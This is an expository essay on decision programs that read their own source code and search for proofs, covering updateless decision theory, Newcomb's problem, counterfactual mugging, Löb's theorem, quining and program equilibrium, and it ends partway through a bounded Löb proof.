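# A decision program that reads its own source code and searches for proofs about its actions

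## Background: choosing when everything is already determined

A proof-searching decision program is given its own source code and the code that computes its payoff. It searches for proofs of statements that link a particular output to a particular payoff, then returns the output with the best payoff it found. Vladimir Slepnev described the construction in a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The post builds on updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 and which holds that a program should choose outputs by their logical consequences. How to choose well is a question in decision theory, but most of the tools used here come from mathematical logic.

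Slepnev's set-up has two programs. The first, agent(), takes no input and returns a whole number that stands for an action. The second, utility(), also takes no input. It calls agent() somewhere in its code and returns a number that measures how well things turned out. (The post calls this program world(), but Slepnev had used utility() in the email from which the post grew.) agent() has access to the full text of both programs. Neither program uses random numbers or sensors, so their text determines what each will return before anyone runs them. The task is still to write agent() so that utility() returns as high a number as possible, for many different utility() programs and without knowing in advance which one it will be.

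To choose between returning 1 and returning 2, agent() has to compare what utility() returns in each case, but one of those cases never happens. If agent() in fact returns 1, then "agent() returns 2" is a false statement about a particular computation, like "7 × 6 = 41", and it is not obvious what it would mean to ask what follows if it were true.

Textbook decision theory doesn't run into this, because it starts from a table that lists the options and their outcomes. Whoever draws up the table has already decided what the chooser could do and what would result. One commenter under Slepnev's post realised that he had been relying on some such notion of "could" without noticing. Here agent() has no table and has to work out the equivalent from two program texts.

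### Maximizing a constant

A program without inputs computes a constant, and trying to make a constant larger sounds confused. A designer can make sense of the goal by writing several versions of agent(), putting each into the same utility(), and seeing which version gets the highest number. Slepnev gave this answer when a reader asked how anyone could compare such programs. The comparison helps designers but not agent() itself, which is one of the versions and can choose only its own output.

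Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) looks at the problem from inside the agent. The code of utility() fixes its value, but agent() may not be able to work that value out from the facts it has derived so far. Usually agent() also cannot derive a statement about its own output, such as "agent() = 1", ahead of time. But by returning 1 it makes the statement true, along with everything that follows from it, including whatever follows about utility(). So agent() maximizes the constant by choosing the output from which the best value of utility() follows.

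On this view, how the code defines the constant matters far more than its value. If utility() is the single line "return 1000000", agent() has nothing to decide, but it does have a decision to make if utility() returns the same million through a computation that includes agent(). This is more an informal explanation than a definition. The people working on the problem in those years had no rigorous general account of what it means to maximize the output of a program that takes no input, so they worked case by case.

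### Newcomb's problem as a program

They kept returning to Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Martin Gardner (1974) devoted his *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, to Nozick's restatement of it. A Being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if the Being predicted that the chooser would take only the second box, and nothing if it predicted that the chooser would take both. The Being has made its prediction and left. Should one take both boxes or only the second?

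The expected-payoff argument supports taking only the second box, because people who do so almost certainly get $1 million, while people who take both almost certainly get $1,000. The dominance argument supports taking both, because the million is already there or it isn't, and either way taking both yields $1,000 more. Of the first 148 readers who wrote in to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured taking only the second box and 37 favoured taking both. Most of the rest thought the set-up impossible or inconsistent, and five proposed some form of cheating.

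With action 1 for taking only the second box and action 2 for taking both, Slepnev's version fits in a few lines (the names of the variables are new here):

```
def utility():
    first = 1000
    second = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return second + (first if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The first call to agent() is the prediction and the second is the choice. Since agent() is deterministic, both calls return the same number, and the only possible results are 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2. This differs slightly from Nozick's problem, because his Being is almost certainly right while the program's predictor cannot be wrong. The payoffs of $1,001,000 and $0, which the dominance argument relies on, therefore cannot occur. A two-boxer could fairly object that the program assumes away the interesting part of the problem.

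Newcomb himself had a variant that is closer to the program's situation. The predictor writes down a whole number, and the chooser gets the million only if the number is prime. To the objection that no choice can determine whether a number is prime, Nozick replied, on behalf of those who believe in backward causation, that the choice affects which number the predictor wrote. That reply is unavailable in the program version, which contains only mathematical facts, because what agent() returns is as fixed as the primality of 17.

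It may seem that agent() could get by without any logic. It could take the text of utility(), replace each call to agent() with 1, run the result, do the same with 2, and keep the better number. (Running utility() unaltered would be hopeless, since utility() calls agent(), which would run utility() again, and so on without end.) On the program above the replacement trick works perfectly well, and Slepnev admitted when pressed that his own method adds little to it in such cases. But Nesov changed one line:

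```
    second = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
```

Here agent2() is a different piece of code that computes the same output as agent(), as a good predictor might. The replacement trick now changes only the choice, not the prediction. Whatever agent2() returns, plugging in 2 gives 1,000 more than plugging in 1, so the trick leads the agent to take both boxes. agent2() also returns 2, and the payoff is 1,000. This is the dominance argument in code. Nesov concluded that the agent should work out for itself which parts of utility() depend on its output, rather than have the problem statement mark them. If it can prove that agent2() and agent() return the same number, it will find that the prediction is one of those parts.

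So agent() searches for proofs. In the first version of the program, the statements "agent() = 1 implies utility() = 1000000" and "agent() = 2 implies utility() = 1000" are both easy to prove without using the code inside agent(). An *action-utility theorem* is a proved statement of this form with particular numbers. How useful such a theorem is depends on the exact meanings of "proved" and "implies", which differ from their everyday meanings.

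### Proofs as numbers

A formal theory consists of axioms and of rules for deriving further statements from them. The theory that matters here is Peano arithmetic, PA for short, the standard formal theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms govern the step from one number to the next, addition and multiplication. It also has induction: if something holds of 0, and holds of the next number whenever it holds of a number, then it holds of all of them. Two of the axioms amount to x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1, and they suffice for a proof that 2 + 2 = 4:

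2 + 2 = (2 + 1) + 1 = ((2 + 0) + 1) + 1 = (2 + 1) + 1 = 3 + 1 = 4.

PA is a theory of numbers, but it can express facts about programs because a program is a text, and a text becomes a number once every character has a code. If the character 0 has the code 11 and the equals sign has the code 12, the formula "0=0" becomes 111211. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it has a number too. Kurt Gödel introduced this kind of coding in his work on the limits of formal theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that the details of the coding hardly matter so long as a machine can translate in both directions. Once coded, "program number p returns 42" and "number x codes a proof of formula number y" are statements about numbers, and PA can prove or refute many of them. Whenever a program halts, PA proves what it returns, because a finished run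 is a finite calculation that a proof can retrace. For a program that multiplies 7 by 6, PA proves that the output is 42 and that it is not 41. Likewise, if agent() halts with output 1, there is a PA proof, possibly an enormous one, that agent() = 1.

A machine can check a proof by confirming that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, as a reader can do with the sum above. But no algorithm can decide for every statement of arithmetic whether PA proves it. A machine can go through all possible proofs one by one, and it will eventually find a proof of the statement if one exists, but otherwise it will search forever. Slepnev's program avoids this with a proof limit, a fixed maximum length for the proofs it checks. Only finitely many proofs are that short, so the search ends.

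### What "implies" means here

The "implies" in an action-utility theorem is material implication. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* defines it, "if P then Q" is false when P is true and Q is false, and true in all other cases. So a false premise makes the implication true no matter what comes after it: "if 7 × 6 = 41, then utility() = 5" is true. Mathematicians live with this happily. For sentences about what would have happened it is a disaster, because, as Willard Van Orman Quine pointed out in 1950, every counterfactual with a false premise would come out true. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* counts this among the reasons why logicians went looking for other accounts of "if".)

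The trouble arises easily in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that agent() returns 2 and gets 1,000. Then "agent() = 1 implies utility() = 0" is true because its premise is false, and "agent() = 2 implies utility() = 1000" is also true. An agent that relied on these two statements would take both boxes, which would keep the statements true. A commenter on Slepnev's post built a trap of this kind for an agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs. So implications can be true and still be a bad guide to choice. The pair that Slepnev's agent finds is a better guide because the agent can prove both implications from the code of utility() before anything settles which premise is false.

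*In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) argues that such paradoxes arise because people misread the formula. It describes how truth values go together, but readers take it as a claim about counterfactual dependence. This may well be a good defence of the formula, but it does little to help a chooser who wants to know about counterfactual dependence and has only the formula to work from.

In classical logic, which PA uses, a contradiction also implies every statement, a property logicians call explosion. Suppose both P and not-P. P implies "P or Q" for any Q, and not-P rules out P, so Q follows. For example, P can be "0 = 1" and Q can be "utility() = 1000000000". Some logics block this argument (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) surveys them), but PA as it stands does not. If agent() can prove that it will not return 2, it can therefore also prove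 "agent() = 2 implies utility() = u" for every number u, which makes comparing payoffs meaningless. This problem came up in the discussion under Nesov's post.

### What PA cannot prove about itself

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Nearly all mathematicians believe PA is both. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. For PA, the unprovable sentence is "no number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1". The sentence can be proved from stronger assumptions, as Gerhard Gentzen did in 1936.

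The theorem also shows that a theory can be consistent without being sound. If we add the axiom "some number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1" to PA, the resulting theory is consistent because PA cannot refute the axiom, but it is unsound because the axiom is false. For instance, the theory proves that a program searching for a contradiction in PA will eventually find one and halt, although the program actually runs forever.

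In 1955 Martin Löb proved a theorem that, in the form the later arguments need, says that if PA proves "if S is provable in PA, then S", then PA proves S. So even for a single statement, PA can prove that its provability would imply its truth only if PA can already prove the statement itself. The second incompleteness theorem is a special case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes. If PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove "if 0 = 1 is provable in PA, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1.

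Löb's theorem is easy to misapply. In *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) poses a puzzle in which a careless use of the theorem leads to the conclusion that 2 = 1. The mistake is to assume that the theorem's premise only has to be true, when PA must also prove it. "If PA proves 2 = 1, then 2 = 1" is true because PA does not prove 2 = 1, but PA does not prove this premise either, so the theorem does not apply.

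Programs that search for proofs can meet that condition. Suppose a program searches through all PA proofs, of any length, for a proof that it returns 1, and returns 1 as soon as it finds one. (A program can refer to its own code through quining, a standard programming trick.) This program does halt, though that isn't obvious at first. PA proves from the program's code that "if PA proves that the program returns 1, then the program returns 1". By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the program returns 1, so the search finds a proof and the program returns 1. If every 1 were replaced with 2, the program would return 2 instead.

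## 2009: updateless decision theory and the part it left unspecified

Slepnev's program fills a gap in a design that Wei Dai posted on LessWrong in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky had not yet published his "timeless" decision theory, and Dai didn't expect to see it soon, so Dai put together an alternative from ideas on the forum and a few of his own. The name "updateless decision theory", or UDT, came later, according to *Timeline of decision theory*, a wiki page that Issa Rice started.

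Dai reasoned from the point of view of an AI's decision algorithm, which he called S. S has access to its own source code, receives a bit string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output string Y. "Run S" doesn't answer how S should choose Y, because the question is what code S should consist of. Dai therefore asked what would follow if S returned Y rather than some other string Z on input X.

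### What follows from an output

If a program P runs S on input X as a subroutine, P receives Y, and tracing the rest of P's run shows what difference this makes. Dai called such effects the computational consequences of Y. Logical consequences form a wider class. They include effects on a program that never calls S but calls some other code, S′, that always returns the same output as S for the same input, though the two may not share a single line. The connection can also be looser. For example, S′ might return only the first bit of S's output, or match S on only some inputs.

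In Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, agent2() plays the part of S′, and the replacement trick fails there because it captures only computational consequences.

Dai modeled the universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it, so preferences about the world become preferences about how that program runs. Dai listed translating the first kind of preference faithfully into the second as a major open problem.

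### The decision rule

S may be unable to identify which program corresponds to the universe, so Dai defined its preferences over how a list of programs ⟨P1, P2, …⟩ runs. The execution history E1 records how P1 runs, E2 records how P2 runs, and so on. A utility function U assigns a number to each list of histories E = ⟨E1, E2, …⟩.

On receiving X, S considers every possible output. For each output Y it forms a probability distribution P_Y, where P_Y(E) is the probability that the programs run as E describes if S returns Y. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility:

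Y* = the Y that maximizes Σ P_Y(E) · U(E), where the sum runs over all E.

One reader asked how the choice of output could affect this sum, since both functions in it take only E as an argument. The choice affects the sum through the subscript, because each output has its own distribution.

P_Y expresses uncertainty about computations that S cannot carry out in full, not about chance events such as dice rolls or coin flips. U captures uncertainty about which program is the real world. If S's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, U can be a sum of separate utilities, one for each program, weighted by probability.

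Newcomb's problem shows how much depends on P_Y. Suppose that the predictor's code is too long to trace, and that S assigns probability 0.99 to a correct prediction whichever output it considers. Taking only the second box then has an expected payoff of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, against 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 for taking both. But if S assigns the same probability to a full second box whatever it returns, taking both has an expected payoff 1,000 higher. So the formula doesn't settle the old dispute without a source for P_Y, and Dai simply assumed that S has a "mathematical intuition" subroutine to supply it.

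### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov had posed a harder test in March 2009, in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict people's decisions, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it gives you $10,000 only if you would have paid on tails. The coin has come up tails, you had never heard of the game before, and you will never meet Omega again. Should you pay?

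Being willing to pay has an expected value of −100 × 0.5 + 10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950 before the toss, but after the toss, paying only costs $100. One commenter argued that you should want to be the sort of person who pays, since such people have a 50% chance of getting $10,000, and that being such a person means paying when Omega asks. Another replied that the coin had already landed, so handing over $100 could not improve his chances of anything.

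Bayesian updating favours refusal because an agent that updates gives probability zero to whatever its observations rule out and rescales the rest, so after tails it no longer counts the $10,000. Dai's S doesn't update. It can leave a program out of its calculation if S's output doesn't affect how that program runs, but not on the basis of an observation alone.

Dai wrote the problem as a short program, with the sides of the coin swapped so that Omega asks for money on heads. Slightly condensed, it looks like this:

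```
def P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads" and S("heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "tails" and predict(S, "heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

S maximizes the average of the two final balances. The "heads" run is easy to evaluate because the text of P contains a call to S. It ends with 0 if S pays and with 100 if S refuses. The "tails" run contains no request for a decision, only a call to predict(), whose code Dai left out. It ends with 10,100 if predict() returns "pay" and with 100 otherwise. To evaluate this run, S needs the probability p that predict() returns "pay" if S("heads") does, and the probability q that predict() returns "pay" if S("heads") doesn't. S calls the mathematical intuition module for these probabilities.

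Paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000p) = 50 + 5,000p. Refusing has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000q) = 100 + 5,000q. So S pays if p exceeds q by more than 0.01. Dai required only that the margin be large enough, without this specific threshold. With a flawless predictor, p is 1 and q is 0, so paying is worth $5,050 and refusing is worth $100, a difference of exactly Nesov's $4,950. If the module finds no connection between predict() and S, then p equals q and S refuses.

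Dai credited Nesov with the idea of solving the problem by not updating. The solution depends on which programs S cares about and the weight of each. A commenter under Nesov's post imagined No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would refuse Omega. If No-mega's world has weight w and Omega's has weight 1 − w, refusing is worth 10,000w and paying is worth 4,950(1 − w), so paying is better only if w is below about one third. Another commenter answered that once Omega has appeared, its existence is given, while No-mega's remains extremely unlikely. That is a fair answer, but it is an argument about the weights, which Dai's rule takes as given.

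### Learning without updating

Despite its name, an updateless agent can use evidence, as Dai's second example shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, S receives the colours drawn so far and returns a probability that the next ball is red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up, and its goal is to maximise its average score over all 10! possible orders of drawing the balls.

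S's answer to the input "red" affects the score only in the orders that start with red. The second ball is also red in 4/9 of those orders, so answering 4/9 gives the best average score. An agent that updates after seeing one red ball would give the same answer, because four of the nine remaining balls are red, but S reaches it without discarding the orders that start with white.

### Choosing a whole mapping

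In the urn example, S can work out its answer to each input separately because each answer adds its own term to the score. Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for the input received would always match the best overall strategy. In February 2010 he published a counterexample and a correction in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. He called the corrected theory UDT1.1, and the 2009 version became known as UDT1.

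In the counterexample, a program runs S twice, once with input 1 and once with input 2. Each run returns A or B, and each earns $10 if the outputs differ and nothing if they match. S can't tell which letter is better on one input without knowing what it returns on the other. The problem favours neither letter. If S breaks ties alphabetically, both runs return A and earn nothing.

UDT1.1 first sets the input aside and compares complete mappings from inputs to outputs, of which there are four here. "A on both" and "B on both" earn nothing, while "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" each earn $20 in total. The alphabetical rule now picks "A on 1, B on 2". Both runs do this calculation and arrive at the same mapping, and then each run looks up the output for its own input.

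Tyrrell McAllister's *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011) formalizes both versions. In UDT1 the module is a function M(X, Y, E), the probability that the programs run as E describes if the algorithm returns Y on input X. For each X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1. In UDT1.1 the module is a function M(f, E) of an input-output mapping f and the histories E. The algorithm finds the mapping f* that maximizes Σ M(f, E) · U(E) and returns f*(X). The search doesn't depend on X, so the algorithm needs to run it only once, but it can be very large. With two possible outputs and 20 possible inputs, there are already more than a million mappings.

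McAllister doubted that the counterexample required a new theory. He described a module for UDT1 that assigns probability 1 to the other run returning B on input 1, and to the other run returning A on input 2. With this module, UDT1 earns the $20. Nesov called this cheating, because McAllister had picked the winning strategy first and then written it into the module. Nesov had the stronger argument. He understood the module as a general algorithm that computes probabilities from the world program's code, and nothing in that code favours A on input 1. If designers can tailor the module to each problem, they can make UDT1 do nearly anything, and the theory no longer explains why a choice is right.

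### The module's job

For every possible output of S, even one that S will never return, the formula requires the module to supply a probability distribution over the ways all the listed programs might run. The module also has to detect when code depends on S, even if that code looks nothing like S and nobody has marked it. Dai wanted it to do this for more than a few toy programs. He suggested that by default S should care about all mathematical structures, in case they all physically exist, as the cosmologist Max Tegmark has proposed. The module would then need to assign sensible probabilities in every area of mathematics that S's decisions might affect.

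A commenter proposed a way to avoid most of this work. In his version, the world program contains marked calls to an "oracle" that returns the agent's future output, and the agent replaces those calls with each action in turn. He argued that without the marks the agent couldn't find the predictions reliably. Rice's theorem supports this argument, because no algorithm can decide, for every program, a non-trivial question about what that program computes. Dai instead concluded from the theorem that an agent, which cannot avoid such questions, has to use methods that sometimes give wrong answers, and therefore needs a way to handle mathematical uncertainty. He also pointed out that whoever adds the marks may already have solved most of the problem for the agent.

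Dai described handling this uncertainty, now usually called logical uncertainty, as an open problem. Standard probability theory is little help, because it gives probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what one already accepts. The trillionth digit of pi follows from the definition of pi, so the theory treats it as certain even for someone who hasn't calculated it and is in doubt. Dai wasn't sure that maximizing expected utility was the right response to this uncertainty, and he called that rule a temporary placeholder.

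In the discussions, Gary Drescher, who wrote *Good and Real*, raised a separate problem with evaluating outputs that S won't return. Suppose action A6 is worth 6, action A7 is worth 7, and S has the premise that it always picks the best action. When evaluating A6, S could infer that if it picks A6, then A6 must be worth at least 7. Dai answered that S would instead evaluate A6 by running the world program with "return A6" in place of S. But this is the replacement trick again, which fails when the world contains something like agent2(), and Dai acknowledged that his answer assumed the module worked this way.

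Yudkowsky congratulated Dai on reaching what he considered the key insight behind his own theory, that the consequences of a decision are the consequences of a computation having a particular output. When Yudkowsky then credited him with a decision algorithm, Dai objected that the proposal still had "huge gaps" and that he had little idea how to handle logical uncertainty systematically. Slepnev's program, written the following year, works on a much smaller problem. Since agent() takes no input, a mapping is just a single action, and UDT1.1 gives the same result as UDT1. agent() searches for proofs instead of using the module.

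## 1938 to July 2010: how a program gets hold of its own source code

agent() takes no input, yet it needs the full text of utility(), and that text includes agent() itself. So agent() must somehow produce a copy of its own source code. Logicians had known how to do this since the 1930s. Slepnev used the technique in July 2010, a month before he posted agent(), in a puzzle about a program that searches for a proof of what it will itself return.

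### A text that contains itself

A program can't get its own full text by having that text pasted in as a string, because a finite text can't contain a complete copy of itself plus anything else. If the program is 500 characters long, pasting in its text makes it about 1,000 characters long, and the string no longer matches. Pasting in the longer text only makes the program longer again. In the lecture notes *The Recursion Theorem*, the same worry appears as a paradox about machines. A machine that builds another machine would seem to have to be more complicated than the one it builds, so no machine could build a copy of itself, yet living things are machines and do exactly that.

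A program could also read its own file from disk. People who write self-printing programs for fun regard this as cheating. It would be awkward here too, because a proof about what agent() returns would need an extra assumption about the contents of the disk.

What works is to store part of the text and compute the rest. Consider this instruction:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

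Anyone who follows it writes out the instruction itself. The same words appear twice, once as an order and once as the text the order applies to. The quoted part doesn't contain a further quotation, so there is no regress. Quine used this device to write a paradox without the word "this": "yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation. Douglas Hofstadter named self-printing programs "quines" after him in 1979, and *quining* now means writing a program so that it can compute its own full text.

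Here is a quine in Python:

```
t = 't = %r; print(t %% t)'; print(t % t)
```

The first half stores a template in the variable t. The template has a gap, written %r, which Python fills with a quoted version of whatever it receives. The double percent sign is Python's way of writing a single percent sign inside a template. The expression t % t fills the template with the template:

- The template starts with "t = ", which Python copies.
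- Python replaces the gap with the template in quotation marks, and leaves the inside of that quotation alone, double percent sign included.
- Python copies the rest, "; print(t %% t)", with the double percent sign turned into a single one.

The result is the line above, character for character.

Printing is incidental. A program can keep the result in a variable and do something else with it:

```
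t = 't = %r\nme = t %% t\nprint(len(me))'
me = t % t
print(len(me))
```

(The \n marks a line break inside the string.) After the second line, the variable me holds the text of the whole program, including the third line, which hasn't run yet. The third line prints the length of that text, which is 67 characters. Any other last line would do, as long as the template has the same line at its end. For instance, it could pass the text to a proof search:

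```
t = 't = %r\nme = t %% t\nprint(1 if proves(me, 1, LIMIT) else 0)'
me = t % t
print(1 if proves(me, 1, LIMIT) else 0)
```

Suppose proves(p, n, LIMIT) checks every proof up to length LIMIT and reports whether one of them shows that the program with text p outputs n. A complete version would also have to define proves and LIMIT and include those definitions in the template, which would make the template long but still finite.

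### Kleene's recursion theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can always be written to obtain its own source code. Moschovakis (2010) recounts in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* that the proof takes up the last two lines of a section in a short note on another subject.

Give every program a number, and write {e}(x) for the output of program number e on input x. If the program never halts on x, then {e}(x) is undefined. The proof needs two facts about the numbering. Every computable function has a program number, including functions that are undefined for some inputs. And there is a computable function S that writes a value into a program in place of its first input:

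{S(e, y)}(x) = {e}(y, x).

S takes the text of a two-input program, adds a line that sets the first input to y, and returns the text of the resulting one-input program.

The *recursion theorem* says that for every computable function f(p, x) there is a program number z such that, for every x,

{z}(x) = f(z, x).

Here f can be any computation on a program's code p and an input x. The theorem guarantees that some program performs that computation with its own code as p.

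To prove it, consider the function that takes t and x and returns f(S(t, t), x). It is computable, because f and S are, so it has a program number e. Let z = S(e, e). Then

{z}(x) = {S(e, e)}(x) = {e}(e, x) = f(S(e, e), x) = f(z, x).

Program e is the template. It takes a program number t, writes t into program t, and passes the result to f. S(e, e) is the template filled with itself, like t % t in Python.

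Students once asked Kleene how he had come up with this. He replied, perhaps not seriously, that he had just "fiddled around" with the fact about S. Moschovakis goes through eighteen results in which the theorem plays an important role. One is that some Turing machine (an idealized computer with a tape) starts on a blank tape and writes out its own description.

agent() takes no input, so it needs only the simplest form, {z}() = f(z). If f returns p unchanged, z is a quine.

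f can also run p and add 1 to the output. The theorem still applies, so some program z returns one more than z returns. This isn't a contradiction, because the theorem allows both sides of the equation to be undefined, and here they are. Program z gets its own text and runs it, which starts another copy that does the same, without end. So although the theorem gives a program its own text, the program can't rely on running that text to get information about its output. It has to analyze the text some other way, such as by searching for proofs about it.

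### Both texts at once

agent() needs two texts, its own and that of utility(), and the second contains the first. This looks like a new regress, but another gap takes care of it. The agent stores the text of utility() with a gap where the agent's own code belongs, reconstructs its own text first, and then fills the gap:

```
t = 't = %r\nu = %r\nme = t %% (t, u)\nworld = u %% me\nsearch(me, world)'
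u = '... the code of utility(), with %s where the agent goes ...'
me = t % (t, u)
world = u % me
search(me, world)
```

The variable me ends up with the agent's five lines, and world with the larger program that contains them. The agent can therefore compute a text longer than its own. (The names are new here, and search() stands for everything the agent does next.)

Alternatively, agent() could receive the code of utility() as an argument, so that the same agent could face many problems without being rewritten. A commenter under *Controlling Constant Programs* described Slepnev's agent in nearly this way, with the source code of utility() as its one implicit parameter. Slepnev told a reader that he usually wrote agents without arguments only to keep the proofs uncluttered, and that the results are the same either way. Passing the code as an argument still requires self-reference, because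 utility() must now reconstruct its own text to supply it whenever it calls agent().

In the simplest version of Newcomb's problem, agent() can do without its own text, but it needs the text when its connection to utility() is less direct. Under *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Nesov described a utility() that calls agent1() for the prediction and agent2() for the choice, while the agent has its own code in a third form, agent3(), which doesn't occur in utility(). If the agent can prove that all three programs return the same number, it can decide exactly as it would in the original problem, but it needs the text of agent3() to prove this.

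Slepnev also wanted the agent to handle smaller differences. The copy inside utility() might have spaces or comments that the agent's reconstruction lacks. Comparing the two texts would then give the wrong answer, but a proof that the two programs compute the same output would be easy to find.

### The same trick for sentences

PA also needs self-reference, because the proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence about its own provability. Such sentences are built with the *diagonal lemma*, which is slightly older than Kleene's theorem. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, credits the lemma to Rudolf Carnap in 1934, and Gödel had already used a special case in 1931.

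Let F(x) be any formula about a number x, such as "x is even" or "x is the number of a sentence that PA can prove". The lemma says that there is a sentence D for which PA proves

D if and only if F(the number of D).

So D is equivalent to the claim that D's own number has the property F.

The construction is the one Kleene used. Let d(n) be the number of the sentence obtained by substituting n for the variable in formula number n. Let G(x) be the formula F(d(x)), let g be the number of G, and let D be G(g). By definition, D is F(d(g)). Since formula number g is G, d(g) is the number of G(g), which is D. PA can carry out this calculation, so it proves that D is equivalent to F applied to D's own number.

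If F(x) is "PA does not prove sentence number x", D is the sentence from Gödel's incompleteness proof, which in effect says that it is unprovable. If F(x) is "PA proves sentence number x", D in effect says that it is provable. This second sentence is named after the logician Leon Henkin. PA proves "if D is provable, then D", so by Löb's theorem PA proves D, even though it seems that D could be either true or false without contradiction.

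In the comments on the July puzzle, Dai asked how to turn the sentence from the diagonal lemma, a formula with quantifiers, into a string of program code. Slepnev answered that quining would build the string directly, and added that he had assumed quining and the diagonal lemma were the same thing. They are closely related, but the recursion theorem produces a program that can be run, while the diagonal lemma produces a sentence that PA may or may not be able to prove. Programs that search for proofs about themselves use quining to get their own text, and the diagonal lemma helps to show what their searches will find.

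### Cooperating with an exact copy

By then, game theorists had also used programs that read source code to study the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Critch's version, both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so in the standard analysis both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

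Moshe Tennenholtz changed the game in 2004. Each player submits a program, each program reads the other's source code, and the programs make the moves. He considered a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the three-line template from above, it looks like this (opponent holds the other program's text):

```
t = 't = %r\nme = t %% t\nmove = "C" if opponent == me else "D"'
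me = t % t
move = "C" if opponent == me else "D"
```

If both players submit this program, both get 2. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. So neither player gains by switching, and Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a *program equilibrium*. (Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so the new game makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.)

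Others thought of the program before Tennenholtz. In Filan's podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld dated the set-up to about 1984 and thought people had reinvented it about three times since, finding this same program each time. The mathematician Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls the program CliqueBot and notes that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

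This comparison fails if the programs differ at all, so adding a comment to one of the two copies makes both defect. Critch points out that a version in C++ and a version in Python would also defect against each other. Oesterheld's example on Filan's podcast is a player who writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of the equivalent "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect". The players can avoid the problem by agreeing on a text beforehand, but then they have already done much of the work of cooperating.

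Looser checks of the text create the opposite problem. Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs looked for particular words in the opponent's code. He thought the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

The copy-matching program has its own text but doesn't use it to work out what either program will do, and it would fail to recognize Nesov's agent2(). To recognize an equivalent program whose text differs from its own, a program has to prove something about what both programs do.

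### The July 2010 puzzle

Slepnev posed his puzzle on LessWrong under the title *AI cooperation in practice*. A program A has its own source code and checks all proofs up to length 3^^^^3 (a number in a notation for repeated exponentiation, far too large to write out in digits). If it finds a proof that A returns 1, it returns 1; otherwise it returns 0. The puzzle is to work out what A returns. A is the Python program above that calls proves(me, 1, LIMIT), except that it returns its answer instead of printing it.

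Slepnev thought the answer was 1, but wasn't sure of his proof. He had been studying the subject for four days.

Many readers thought the answer was 0. One argued that before A can return 1, it must determine whether it returns 1, which requires first determining the same thing, and so on until it reaches the limit. Slepnev replied that this shows only that A will never find a proof of that particular kind. A mechanically checks every text up to a certain length, rather than following a line of reasoning about itself, so it finds a proof of any kind if one is short enough. Another reader pointed out that 0 seemed as consistent an answer as 1.

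The intuition behind these replies is strong. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about a similar case, in which each of two programs cooperates if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. All of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

Löb's theorem settles the puzzle if proofs can be any length. With a length limit, the theorem doesn't apply directly, because A's code implies only that A returns 1 if there is a *short enough* proof that it does, and the theorem requires this to hold for a proof of any length. Slepnev therefore reworked the proof of Löb's theorem, keeping track of proof lengths. He described the result as Yudkowsky's cartoon proof in another notation.

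Let N be A's proof limit and R the sentence "A returns 1", and let k be a smaller limit. "n-provable" means that PA has a proof of at most n symbols. In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence B such that PA proves "B if and only if (if B is k-provable, then R)".
2. From A's code, PA proves "if R is N-provable, then R".
3. Suppose B is k-provable. Then PA can prove B, and from B and step 1 it can prove "if B is k-provable, then R". It can also prove that B is k-provable, by writing out the proof of B and checking it. Together these give a proof of R. If N is large enough compared with k, that proof has at most N symbols. So if B is k-provable, then R is N-provable, and PA can prove this too.
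4. By steps 2 and 3, if B is k-provable, then R.
5. By step 1, this is equivalent to B. So PA has proved B.
6. If everything up to here took at most k symbols, then B is k-provable, and PA can confirm this by checking the proof.
7. By steps 4 and 6, R.

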